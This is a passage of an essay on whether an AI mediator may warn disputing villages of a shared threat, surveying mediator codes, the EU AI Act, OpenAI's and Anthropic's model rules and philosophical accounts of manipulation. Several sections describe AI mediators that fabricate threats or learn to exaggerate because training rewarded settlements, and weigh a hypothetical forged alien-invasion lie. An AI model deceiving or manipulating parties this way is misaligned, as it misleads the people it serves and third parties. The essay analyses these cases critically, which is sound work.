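The main American code is the Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which the American Bar Association and two other bodies adopted in 2005. According to the text in the Idaho State Bar's *The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, the code does not have the force of law unless a court or regulator adopts it, but it might still be seen as setting a standard of care, the level of conduct courts use to judge whether a professional was negligent.

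The code begins with self-determination, the principle that the parties decide whether and how to settle. The copy on the Rhode Island Mediators Association's website defines this as a "voluntary, uncoerced" decision in which each party makes free and informed choices. Villagers who accept water meters because the mediator told them the wells would be dry by summer have not made an informed choice, even if nobody pressed them to sign.

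The Standards also forbid a mediator to knowingly misrepresent a material fact. Both the false date and the invented company would break this rule, which has no exception for lies that bring peace. The word "knowingly" is difficult to apply to an AI mediator, because it is hard to say what such a system knows. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, models trained for persuasion became worse at recognising their own fabrications. It may be more useful to ask whether the organisation running the system knew, or should have known, that the system exaggerates.

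The Standards also forbid mediators to undermine the parties' self-determination to raise settlement rates. This clause was presumably meant for ambitious human mediators, but the same risk arises with an AI system whose training rewarded it for each settlement. An organisation that takes the Standards seriously would struggle to justify using such a system.

An accurate warning about the aquifer is easier to justify. Under the Standards, mediators may give information that their training or experience qualifies them to give, and should, where appropriate, tell the parties that it is important to consult other professionals. A human mediator could therefore give both villages the surveys and suggest that they hire a hydrologist, but should be wary of interpreting the surveys without one. An AI mediator might read a survey better than most human mediators do, but the Standards give no way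 to decide whether it is qualified.

The warning must also be impartial, which is difficult if one village has a deeper well and can wait longer. Accurate information is not partial just because it helps one side. But a mediator would be taking sides if it withheld the surveys until the weaker village was wavering and then used them to get a signature.

The equivalent text for peace processes is the United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012), which defines mediation as assistance that a third party gives the parties in a conflict "with their consent". UN News' *UN launches guidance to ensure effective conflict mediation* (2012) lists the guidance's eight fundamentals, which include consent, impartiality and inclusivity but not honesty. Honesty presumably follows from consent, since people who accept help with a negotiation have not agreed to let the helper deceive them.

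The villages could agree in advance to a mediator that sometimes bluffs for their own good, but they would then have reason to doubt every warning it gave, including the true ones.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU AI Act can reach an AI mediator wherever its maker is based. As Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains, the Act applies globally to companies that place AI on the EU market. Article 5 lists the practices it bans outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), has applied since February 2025. It has four elements, and a mediator breaks it only if all of them are present:

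1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

An invented company easily satisfies the first element because the final text covers manipulative and deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, so it would probably have missed a lie told openly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the other two were added after amendments from the European Parliament.

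The ban on manipulation may cover a mediator that learned to exaggerate during training, even if its developer can show that nobody told it to. The word "purposefully" suggests that someone has to intend the manipulation, but Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes wording that covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban applies even where nobody intended to manipulate.

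The second and third elements depend on how much the false claim influenced the villages. The "dry by summer" claim changed nothing if both were about to accept meters anyway, but it probably distorted one village's decision if that village had refused for two years and gave in that afternoon.

A calming lie might not meet the harm requirement. If both villages believe the false date, fit meters and cut their pumping by the amount recommended in the surveys, the mediator has deceived them into a decision they would otherwise have refused. But they have lost little and may have saved their wells, so it would be hard to call the result significant harm.

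The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) support this reading. In one of their examples, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking falls outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The comparison isn't exact, since smokers who open a therapy app presumably want to quit, while the villagers didn't ask to be frightened. The guidelines are also non-binding, as Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* points out, so a court could take a stricter view.

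The ban may well apply if the same words lead a farmer to believe that the wells will be dry by summer and to sell the herd in spring for half its value, because the farmer has then suffered a serious financial loss. The loss need not actually occur, since a reasonable likelihood of harm is enough. In a farming valley, a false date for the end of the water is quite likely to cost somebody a lot of money. A vaguer falsehood that leads only to an agreement is less likely to do so, and the ban probably doesn't cover it. The Model Standards are stricter here because a mediator can break them without harming anyone.

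### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

The Act also has a category of high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they meet certain duties. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. They include AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and AI used "in a similar way" in alternative dispute resolution (settling disputes outside court).

It is unclear whether this category covers an AI mediator. The recitals, which explain the Act's provisions, limit it to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. A system that only summarises what each village wants does little that resembles a judge's research, but one that reads the surveys and the register of water rights and then drafts a binding agreement on pumping comes much closer. Invoking a shared threat may even be what brings a mediator into the category, since it requires interpreting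 evidence about the world.

For now the question has no practical effect. In July 2026 the EU postponed several deadlines by passing Regulation 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties for systems in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from Slovenia's communications regulator. These duties include managing risks, keeping automatic logs, ensuring accuracy and letting a person oversee the system. Until then, a company can offer an AI mediator in the EU without meeting any of them. The delay does not apply to the ban on manipulation.

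It also did not change the provider's duty to design an AI system so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The University of Haifa's automated mediator, which three-quarters of its users took for a person, would today have to be identified as an AI.

But the villagers would learn from the label only that the mediator is an AI, not who paid for it, whether its maker does business with the bottling company, or whether its training rewarded settlements. EU law requires the AI label but not disclosure of the system's purpose, although in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment disclosing the purpose made a difference and the label did not.

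### OpenAI's Model Spec

AI developers decide how their models should treat a business that wants a mediator to lie. OpenAI does so in its public Model Spec, last revised on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, the business that builds an application directs the model within them, and users direct it within the limits set by both. Here the business would be whoever runs the mediation service, and the users would be the villagers.

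In the version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier, honesty was a default that a business could override with an explicit instruction. By default, the model was not to mislead anyone, whether by making untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company has the model pose as a bot called Fred and deflect when a user asks whether it runs on GPT-4. OpenAI marked the evasive answer as correct.

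The override had to be explicit, so a mediation service that told the model only to settle as many disputes as possible had not given it permission to lie. A service that told the model to say "dry by summer" might have, although OpenAI warned that using its models to mislead people could violate its usage policies. OpenAI also said it would not allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. A lie to two villages is targeted, but the Fred example makes it hard to know where OpenAI would draw the line.

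The 2026 revision seems to have kept this structure. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the two versions and finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most of the rules are still defaults that businesses and users can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes these defaults from hard rules, which no business can override. If the rule against lying is still a default, a mediation service can switch it off.

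Two additions to the Spec would help the villagers. In one, OpenAI asks the model to follow relevant professional norms, which for a mediator presumably include the ban on misrepresenting facts. In the other, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A mediator would be doing that if it invented an enemy because the villagers would thank it later. But both additions are defaults, so an explicit instruction may also override them, and OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases.

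### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic calls its own document a constitution. Its January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, describes three "principals" that Claude works for: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on the model, and the users. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, but the constitution is also stricter about honesty than OpenAI's rules are.

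Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, even with white lies. Honesty is not one of Claude's absolute limits, but it is close to one. Creating a false impression through selective emphasis or technically true statements also counts as deception. Claude may appeal to emotion if the appeal is accurate and relevant, so it could tell the villagers that their wells are failing and that they have reason to be afraid.

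An operator can give Claude another name or keep it off certain subjects, but cannot have it manipulate users against their interests, for example with false urgency. The false warning "Dry by summer" is a clear case of this. An operator could argue that the lie is good for the villagers and so isn't "against their interests", but the general rule against deception would still apply.

However, written rules are a poor guide to how models behave. In the conspiracy-theory test by Costello and colleagues, the share of false claims was far higher for Claude Opus 4.6 than for GPT-5.2, the opposite of what you would expect from the two companies' documents. This was a single test, and its instructions invited fabrication, but an organisation choosing an AI mediator should test models on the kind of dispute it handles rather than compare documents.

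### Half-truths

All these rules count a false statement against the mediator, at least by default. They diverge once every sentence is true.

| Rules | "Dry by summer" | The water fell four metres last August (leaving out that it rose again) | A company has applied for your water (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Standards | Forbidden if the mediator knows it is false | Unclear, but conflicts with informed choice | Allowed |
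| EU ban on manipulation | Forbidden if significant harm is likely | The same, if a court finds the omission deceptive | Probably allowed |
| OpenAI's 2025 Spec | Forbidden unless the business explicitly orders it | The same | Allowed |
| Anthropic's constitution | Forbidden | Forbidden if it creates a false impression | Allowed, with some regard for harm to others |

OpenAI's 2025 Spec mentioned selective emphasis in a rule against steering users towards an agenda of the model's "own", wording that doesn't cover an agenda set by the business. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledged that the user may not know about the instruction. A mediation service that wants to advertise a high settlement rate could tell its model to dwell on the bad months, and the model might treat this as an ordinary choice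 of style.

No rule can ban mediators from selecting which findings to mention, because reading out the entire survey would help no one. The Model Standards leave the choice to the mediator's judgement. That works fairly well for people who have trained with other mediators and have a reputation to lose. It is less reassuring for an AI system that makes the same choice in thousands of disputes, because a slight bias towards alarming facts would affect all of them and might not be visible in any single transcript.

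### True warnings about someone else

These rules protect the bottling company less than anyone else in the dispute. The Model Standards are meant to protect the parties, and a mediator who is fair to both villages can still leave them furious with the company. Defamation law doesn't help the company if the warning is true. The EU ban takes harm to other people into account, so it could cover a lie that led villagers to attack the company's drivers. But the ban applies only to manipulative or deceptive techniques, and reading out an entry in a public register isn't one.

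The developers' rules come closer. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's new value of "care" includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, and that minimising harm includes taking account of foreseeable consequences. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should likewise weigh harm to people outside the conversation. Neither set of rules specifies what a mediator should do when an accurate warning is relevant to the dispute but also likely to start a feud. None of these rules contains anything like Sherif's objection to common enemies.

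The UN's principle of inclusivity may be the most useful, because under it mediators should consider people other than the warring parties. With the villages' permission, the mediator could ask the company what it plans to do with the water before anyone holds a meeting about it. In a dispute this small, one phone call might be enough. The answer might alarm and anger the villagers, but they would be reacting to the company's actual plan.

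### Who answers for a misstatement

If a human mediator lies, the parties can complain to whoever appointed the mediator, or sue and cite the Model Standards as the standard of care. An AI mediator has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages. Responsibility could instead fall on the company that trained the model, the business that turned it into a mediator, or the district council or court that sent the villages to it, but each can plausibly blame another.

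Courts have had few chances to settle this. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling suggests that a business can't easily disown what its AI tells people. But it does not bind other courts, and an airline's statement about its own fares is a simpler matter than a mediator's statement about an aquifer.

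EU law doesn't fill the gap. Fines under the AI Act go to public authorities, not to the farmer who sold the herd. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and is due to cover products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, the most likely harm from a bad settlement.

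The settlement may also remain binding. In American contract law, a party can usually cancel an agreement if the other party's false statement led them to agree. If the false statement came from someone else, such as a mediator, the agreement can still hold, provided the other party acted in good faith and has already relied on the agreement. A village that gave up a third of its water because of an invented date might therefore remain bound to a neighbour that also believed the date.

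The villages can resolve much of this themselves before the talks begin. Their agreement to mediate should make one named organisation responsible for what the AI says and require that organisation to keep a transcript both villages can read. The agreement should also let either village reopen the settlement if a factual claim by the mediator turns out to be wrong, without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

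## When naming a threat is legitimate and when it is manipulation

A mediator that warns two villages about a bottling company that doesn't exist has lied. A true warning is harder to judge, because the same words can inform the villages, frighten them into signing an agreement or give them someone to hate. Laws and professional codes give little guidance, but philosophers have examined the problem more closely. They disagree about what manipulation is, and each of their accounts identifies a different way that a true warning can manipulate people.

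### What makes an influence manipulative

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as "hidden influence". In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), they say it works in ways people do not and could not easily notice. If the mediator tells both villages that their wells will fail, hands over the surveys, and says it hopes this will help them settle, it has hidden nothing. On this account it has not manipulated anyone, however frightened the villagers are. The same warning would be manipulation if a firm that sells water meters had secretly paid for it.

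The account of manipulation as hidden influence has trouble explaining pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss, yet most people would call them manipulative. A mediator that brought up the failing wells every ten minutes until the more tired village gave in would also be applying pressure openly.

The philosopher Robert Noggle (1996) argues in *Manipulative Actions* that beliefs, desires and emotions all have ideals, and that a manipulator tries to move someone away from them. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters most in it. Frightening people is therefore fine when there is something to fear, since fear makes them pay attention to a danger such as an approaching tornado. Vividly describing starving children is also fine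 if the speaker thinks the listener has given their suffering too little weight.

But a true statement can be manipulative if it is irrelevant. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off. She and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds her of the possible layoffs so that she will be too anxious to argue. A mediator would do the same if it mentioned the possible closure of the valley's school just before asking a village to accept a pumping limit.

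Noggle judges manipulation by what the influencer thinks the other person should ideally believe or feel, just as lying depends on what the speaker believes. He accepts that someone who sincerely but wrongly warns that the wells will be dry by summer has not manipulated anybody, though such a person may be at fault in other ways, like a sincere racist who spreads fear. This standard is awkward for an AI mediator because it is hard to establish what the system believes. Other philosophers ask whether the belief or emotion really is faulty, whatever the influencer thinks, which is easier to apply to a machine.

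In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage people's capacity for reflection. By this definition, manipulation is a matter of degree, and even a true statement can be manipulative. For example, a health campaign might warn that people who skip some precaution will triple their risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Sunstein considers this mildly manipulative because "triple" alarms people who would not worry about the actual figures, though he thinks it might be justified if it saved enough lives.

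The three accounts judge a true but frightening warning differently. Suppose the mediator shows the villagers photographs of a settlement that people abandoned when its well ran dry. It explains that it wants the danger to feel real, and it gives them the surveys. Susser and colleagues would not object, because the mediator does all of this openly. For Noggle, the warning is manipulative if the mediator means to make the villagers more afraid than the danger warrants. For Sunstein, it depends on whether the villagers can still weigh the evidence after seeing the photographs, which is partly an empirical question. He argues similarly that if graphic warnings on cigarette packets improve people's understanding of the risk, there is a good case that they aren't manipulative.

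No account has won general agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports philosopher Anne Barnhill's view that, for many practical purposes, identifying which feature of an influence is objectionable matters more than agreeing on a definition. That suits a mediator, which needs to know what to check before it speaks. But all of these accounts are about the person being influenced, so they don't address the bottling company's interests.

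### When it is just to treat something as a security threat

Scholars of international relations use the word "securitization" for treating an issue as a security threat, typically to justify emergency measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Rita Floyd has developed a theory of when this is morally permissible. *The Morality of Security* (2020), a review of Floyd's book of the same name, explains that the theory draws on the just war tradition and concludes that emergency measures are sometimes defensible, even if only as a short-term response.

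A *Symposium introduction* on the theory gives five criteria for starting to securitize something. The first is an objective existential threat, meaning a danger sufficiently likely to destroy something or change its essential character. E-International Relations' *Interview* with Floyd summarises the other four. The thing under threat must be worth protecting, and whoever raises the alarm must really be trying to protect it. The response must not do more harm than it prevents, and it must have a reasonable chance of success. Further rules cover how to carry out the response, including that it should be targeted at the threat.

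Floyd also distinguishes "merely" rhetorical securitization, in which someone names a threat and an audience accepts it, from full securitization, in which somebody then behaves differently. An AI mediator can only do the rhetorical kind. But the villagers may then act on the threat, for instance by blocking the road to the company's trucks, so the mediator should consider what they are likely to do in response to its words.

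The failing wells meet these criteria fairly well. People need water to live, the danger is real, and a limit on pumping directly addresses its cause. The company's application is a weaker case because it is not an existential threat until someone shows how much water the company would take.

Right intention is the most revealing requirement for a mediator. A mediator that names the company in order to unite the villages is relying on the threat rather than trying to remove it, and would lose its best means of uniting them if the company withdrew. It can therefore fail Floyd's test even when the company is real and what it says about the company is true. Floyd wrote for governments and emergency powers, and a remark in a village hall is a much smaller thing, but the mediator faces the same temptation to use a threat for another purpose.

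### Six tests for a warning

Together with the evidence from camps, experiments and peace talks, these theories suggest six tests. A warning should pass all of them.

1. **Truth.** The available evidence supports every factual claim in the warning. It is not enough that the mediator, or its maker, sincerely believes it.
2. **Proportion.** After hearing the warning, the parties think the danger about as likely, as near and as serious as the evidence indicates.
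3. **Relevance.** The danger bears on something the parties have to decide in this dispute.
4. **Openness.** The warning would still give the parties a reason to act if they knew exactly why the mediator had chosen to say it.
5. **Fairness to third parties.** Anyone the warning blames has had a chance to answer, and the mediator describes what they have done without inviting hostility towards them.
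6. **Freedom to refuse.** The parties can check the evidence, take their time and say no, and the mediator will not penalise them for it.

A mediator that reports last August's fall in the water level but leaves out the winter's recovery fails the test of proportion, because that test concerns what people end up believing. The mediator can easily measure this by asking each village when it now expects the wells to fail, and can correct anyone who says next year.

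Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing a chatbot's purpose and instructions made people less responsive even to accurate claims. Almost no honest warning would pass a test that required it to work equally well after disclosure. The test is whether people still have a reason to settle once they know why the mediator raised the threat. Villagers who learn that the mediator mentioned the wells to encourage a settlement still have that reason, because their wells are failing. If the mediator made up the company, villagers who find out lose their reason to settle and are left with a grievance.

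Openness is not enough either. Sunstein points out that subliminal advertising would not become acceptable if the cinema announced it beforehand. If a mediator admitted that it planned to wear the villagers down, they would be no freer to refuse.

Here is how the four possible statements in the aquifer dispute do:

| Test | "Both wells will fail if pumping goes on as it is" | "A bottling company is seeking the water rights of both villages" | "The wells will be dry by summer" | "A company is coming for the water" (none is) |
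|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Proportion | Passes only with a date | Passes if the villagers know that nobody has granted the application | Fails by most of a decade | Fails, as there is no evidence |
| Relevance | Passes | Passes, since it affects how much water there is to share | Passes | Fails, as the danger does not exist |
| Openness | Passes | Depends on why the mediator says it | Fails | Fails |
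| Third parties | Passes, as it accuses no outsider | Fails until the company has had a chance to answer | Passes | Fails, as suspicion may fall on a real company |
| Freedom to refuse | Passes if both villages have the surveys and time to read them | Passes if they can check the register | Fails, because the false deadline takes away their time | Fails, because they have nothing to check |

Even the first statement, "Both wells will fail," needs a date, because a worried farmer may think they will fail next year. The mediator should add that the surveys suggest this could happen in about ten years.

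The kind of wrong also depends on which test a statement fails. The false date deceives the villagers. The accurate remark about the company may deceive nobody but still be unfair to the company, which isn't present.

### Rewriting the second and third statements

The second statement can pass. After consulting the villages privately and giving the company a chance to answer, the mediator could say:

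> "The register shows that a bottling company has applied for the water rights of both villages. Nobody has decided on the application yet. I asked the company how much water it wants, and you both have its full reply. I am telling you because approval would change how much water you have to share. You can object whether or not you reach an agreement with each other."

This version is much duller than the original, partly on purpose. Its last sentence matters most because it separates opposing the company from agreeing to the settlement. A village that wants to fight the application does not have to accept a bad share of the water to gain an ally.

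The third statement cannot pass as a claim about this summer. Once the mediator corrects the date, it has turned into the first statement, and the urgency has gone. There may be honest urgency elsewhere, though. Suppose the villages' best remedy is a pipeline that would take six years to approve and build. If the wells could fail in ten years, the villages have about four years in which to decide. The mediator could say:

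> "Based on the surveys, both wells could fail in about ten years if pumping continues at the current rate. The surveys give no indication that either will be dry this summer. A pipeline would take about six years, so you would need to decide within about four to have it in time. All of these figures are uncertain, and a hydrologist you both trust should check them before you rely on them."

If there is no real deadline of this kind, the mediator has to do without one.

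Nothing can make the fourth statement legitimate, but the mediator could instead ask what the two villages would do if a company did apply for their water. This would not deceive anyone, but it is unknown whether it would calm them, and Flade's weaker results with brief reminders of a threat are not encouraging.

### A lie that would stop a war

Sunstein (2016), in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, treats what manipulation is and when it might be justified as separate questions. So a defender of benevolent lies can accept all six tests and still argue that a mediator should sometimes fail them.

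Ronald Reagan once remarked on "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if people faced an alien threat. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* (Grueter, 2026) quotes the line in a review of how groups come to cooperate. Reagan's threat was openly hypothetical, but an AI mediator could present one as real. Suppose two countries are at war, and the mediator can forge telescope data showing an alien fleet that will reach Earth in thirty years. Both governments would believe it and stop fighting.

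There is a serious case for the lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden, and notes that few philosophers would call this wrong on balance. A common view is that manipulation always counts against an act but can be outweighed by something more important, such as saving many lives. Unlike a lie about a bottling company or a rival state, a lie about invented aliens also cannot be unfair to those it blames, because they do not exist.

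The argument depends on how likely the lie is to be exposed, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a lasting peace would prevent 50,000 deaths. If someone exposes the lie, the war resumes, and because neither side will trust a mediator again, it kills 30,000 more people than it would have without the lie. If the chance of exposure is q, the lie saves an average of 50,000 × (1 − q) − 30,000 × q lives, or 50,000 − 80,000q. Suppose also that honest mediation has a one in five chance of achieving the same peace, so it saves 10,000 lives on average. The lie then saves more lives on average if q is below one half.

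So arithmetic alone does not rule the lie out, but q is hard to know. Every observatory on Earth would be looking for the fleet. If the secret has to last thirty years, a total risk of exposure of one half means a risk of about 2.3% a year. In the thirtieth year, no fleet arrives, and the two countries may or may not have better reasons by then to stay at peace.

The numbers also leave out what people would do in the meantime. Both countries would arm against the invaders and still have the weapons afterwards. Each might suspect the other of secretly negotiating with the aliens, much as American partisans may have suspected each other over foreign enemies. Their original quarrel would also remain. Grueter notes that alliances against outsiders rarely produce complete mergers, and the nations of the Iroquois Confederacy kept their autonomy within it.

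On grounds of welfare alone, we should celebrate the manipulator Sunstein imagines, who cares only about the people being manipulated, knows everything relevant and never makes a mistake. But real manipulators are unlikely to be benign or all-knowing, and someone who meant well would usually try persuasion first. The bomb case avoids much of this difficulty because the interrogator deceives one wrongdoer about one thing for a few hours. Sunstein also thinks that people who threaten serious harm, such as kidnappers, have forfeited their right to be treated with respect. The alien lie deceives billions of innocent people for decades about whether they and their children have a future.

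A lie may still be the lesser wrong in an emergency where people are about to die, nothing honest will work in time, and the lie needs to last only hours. Even then, an AI mediator should not decide whether to lie. If its rules let it lie whenever it judges the stakes high enough, parties in every serious dispute will have to wonder whether it is lying to them, and they will doubt its true warnings when those matter most. People who will be held accountable for the decision should make it, and they should not tell the lie through the mediator.

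The aquifer dispute is far less extreme. Nobody is about to die, perhaps ten years remain, and the mediator can give a true warning. Sherif's staged water failure was much milder than the alien lie but less necessary, since the boys later cooperated to get a film when there was no danger.

### Every description leaves something out

A defender of strong warnings might say that a mediator can't avoid influencing people. It has to choose which findings to mention and in what order, so it may as well choose the ones that bring peace. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (Hansen and Jespersen, 2013) attributes a similar argument to Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who defended "nudges", small changes to how officials present choices. It reports their view that opposing nudges is a non-starter because the setting in which citizens decide always influences them.

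The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with an example. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another. He notices a rival for the same job standing by the door and bumps him out of the train just as the door closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse this bump. Similarly, every summary leaves something out, but that does not excuse leaving out the winter's rainfall because knowing about it would calm the villagers.

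The objection is right that there is no neutral summary. "A third of the water has gone" and "two-thirds of the water is left" may both be true, and a doctor who gives both the survival rate and the death rate still has to give one of them first. If an equally accurate description would be likely to change the decision, a mediator should give both descriptions. Otherwise, the choice hardly matters. The mediator should also give both villages the figures in the same order, so that neither hears a more alarming version.

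This won't settle every case, because people disagree about what is relevant, and Noggle admits there is no procedure for deciding it. A mediator that is unsure whether to mention something can ask the parties what they would want to know, which takes a few minutes and leaves the choice with them.

### Silence misleads too

A mediator can also manipulate people by not mentioning a threat. On Noggle's account, deliberately leaving out relevant information is manipulative. One of his cases is a charity that collects for a good cause and does not mention that most of the money goes on overheads, including large salaries. If two villages are close to signing a twenty-year agreement to share water that surveys suggest may be gone in ten, a mediator that keeps quiet about the surveys because a deal is near is doing much the same.

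Floyd's later book, *The Duty to Secure*, is about when acting on a real existential threat is morally required as well as permitted, according to BISA's *Author meets critics* (2024), the programme entry for a discussion of the book. A mediator has no emergency powers, so any duty it has is far more modest. It should make sure that both parties have the evidence of a danger that bears on their agreement, but it has no duty to make that evidence dramatic.

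Deciding when to give a warning is harder. The peace talks in Aceh and Sri Lanka suggest that a warning helps more once the parties are making progress, so the mediator might hold it back at first. That would be manipulation if the villages did not know the surveys existed. The mediator can avoid this by telling both villages at the start that it has the surveys, that they contain bad news about the water, and that either village can read them at any time. It can then suggest discussing them in the third session. But it must not wait if someone is about to do something irreversible, such as paying for a deeper well.

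If the mediator decides that naming the company would be inflammatory and says nothing, the villages may divide up water they are about to lose. Fairness to the company affects how the mediator talks about the application, but it doesn't justify hiding a public record from the people it affects.

### When unity buries a just complaint

A warning can look like peace-making when it mainly quietens the side that has been treated worse. *The Irony of Harmony* (Saguy, Tausch and colleagues, 2009) tested whether friendly contact has this effect. The first of its two studies gave some groups of participants more power than others by letting them decide how to divide course credits. A stronger and a weaker group then met and discussed either their similarities or their differences.

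Members of the weaker groups who had talked about what they had in common came away expecting fairer treatment from the stronger groups, but the stronger groups treated them less fairly than they expected.

The second study was a survey of Arab citizens of Israel. Those who reported more positive contact with Jews had better attitudes towards them and thought them fairer, and those who thought Jews fairer gave less support to social change towards equality. The survey can't show which came first, because people who already think the situation is fair may make more friends on the other side. The groups in the first study had no history together, and neither study involved a shared threat. But a threat that makes two villages feel like one valley relies on the same sense of common identity, so the risk probably applies there too.

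This could happen with water. Suppose two villages share an aquifer that can supply 75 units a year. The larger village pumps 80 units, and the smaller one, with 40% of the people, pumps 20. After a moving session about the valley's future, somebody proposes that everyone cut back by a quarter. The larger village would get 60 units and the smaller one 15, and it would feel like a shared sacrifice. Equal shares per person would give them 45 and 30. The smaller village had this complaint before the warning, and the warning has made it seem petty to bring up.

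The mediator should still mention the danger. If the smaller village has the shallower well, that well will run dry first, and hiding this from its people would not protect them. Scarcity also makes their complaint more important, because an unfair share of 75 units hurts more than an unfair share of 100. The mediator can write down each side's complaints before it gives the warning, and go back to every one of them before anybody signs. If the smaller village has dropped its claim to a larger share, the mediator should ask it privately why. The village has a good reason if it looked at the figures and found the cut fair, but not if it only felt that this was the wrong time to object.

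Peace may then take longer, or may not come at all. A slightly unfair agreement may well be better than two dry wells, but the smaller village should make that judgement itself, after seeing the numbers.

### One mediator, millions of listeners

The tests apply differently to an AI mediator than to a human one. A human mediator who exaggerates a threat misleads the people in one room, but an AI mediator may bring the same habits to a million disputes, and it can tailor each warning to its listener.

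Intention matters less, because a mediator that learns from its settlement rate may end up frightening people even though nobody told it to. Philosophers disagree about whether to call this manipulation. Of the answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Klenk's is the most useful here. He treats manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which someone influences people without regard to whether the method shows them real reasons. On that view, developers who rewarded settlements and never checked what the villagers came to believe could not defend themselves by saying that the system had no bad intentions. Klenk's view is also a reason to judge a warning's truth and proportion by the evidence rather than the speaker's state of mind.

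A mediator should explain the surveys in each village's language, and in simpler words to someone who has never read one, but it should not describe a different danger to each village. If it tells one village that children will have nothing safe to drink and the other that land prices will collapse, each is deciding based on a warning chosen to sway it, even if both claims are true. As a simple safeguard, the mediator could let each village read any warning it gave the other. Tailoring added very little to persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, so the risk may be smaller than people fear, at least for now. But those experiments tested political arguments between strangers, whereas a mediator hears in confidence what each side is afraid of.

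Scale changes the test of fairness to third parties more than it changes the others. Suppose the same bottling company has applied for water in 300 valleys, and in each one the mediator tells the villagers about the local application accurately, calmly and in proportion. Across the country, hundreds of thousands of people will have heard about the same company from the same source in the middle of a quarrel, and some of them will want someone to blame. This could produce the larger conflict that Sherif feared, even though nobody chose to create a common enemy. The service's operator should count how often it names the same outsider and give that outsider a standing right of reply.

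A lie also does more harm, if discovered, when the mediator is widely used. If people in one valley discover that the mediator invented a company, people in every other valley have a reason to doubt what the same system told them. In the war example, exposing the lie prolonged one war. For a mediator used everywhere, the harm would extend to every dispute in which people then ignored a true warning.

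The same scale makes small exaggerations easier to catch for someone who looks at many disputes together. Suppose that after each set of talks one villager estimates when the wells will fail, and that these estimates typically differ from the surveys' by about four years in either direction. If the mediator made the danger seem half a year nearer than it is, no one could detect the exaggeration from a single dispute. Over 1,000 disputes, the uncertainty in the average estimate shrinks to 4 ÷ √1,000, or about 0.13 years, so a half-year shift would stand out. No human mediator handles enough cases for this check, but an AI mediator's operator could run it every month and publish all the results, including unfavorable ones.
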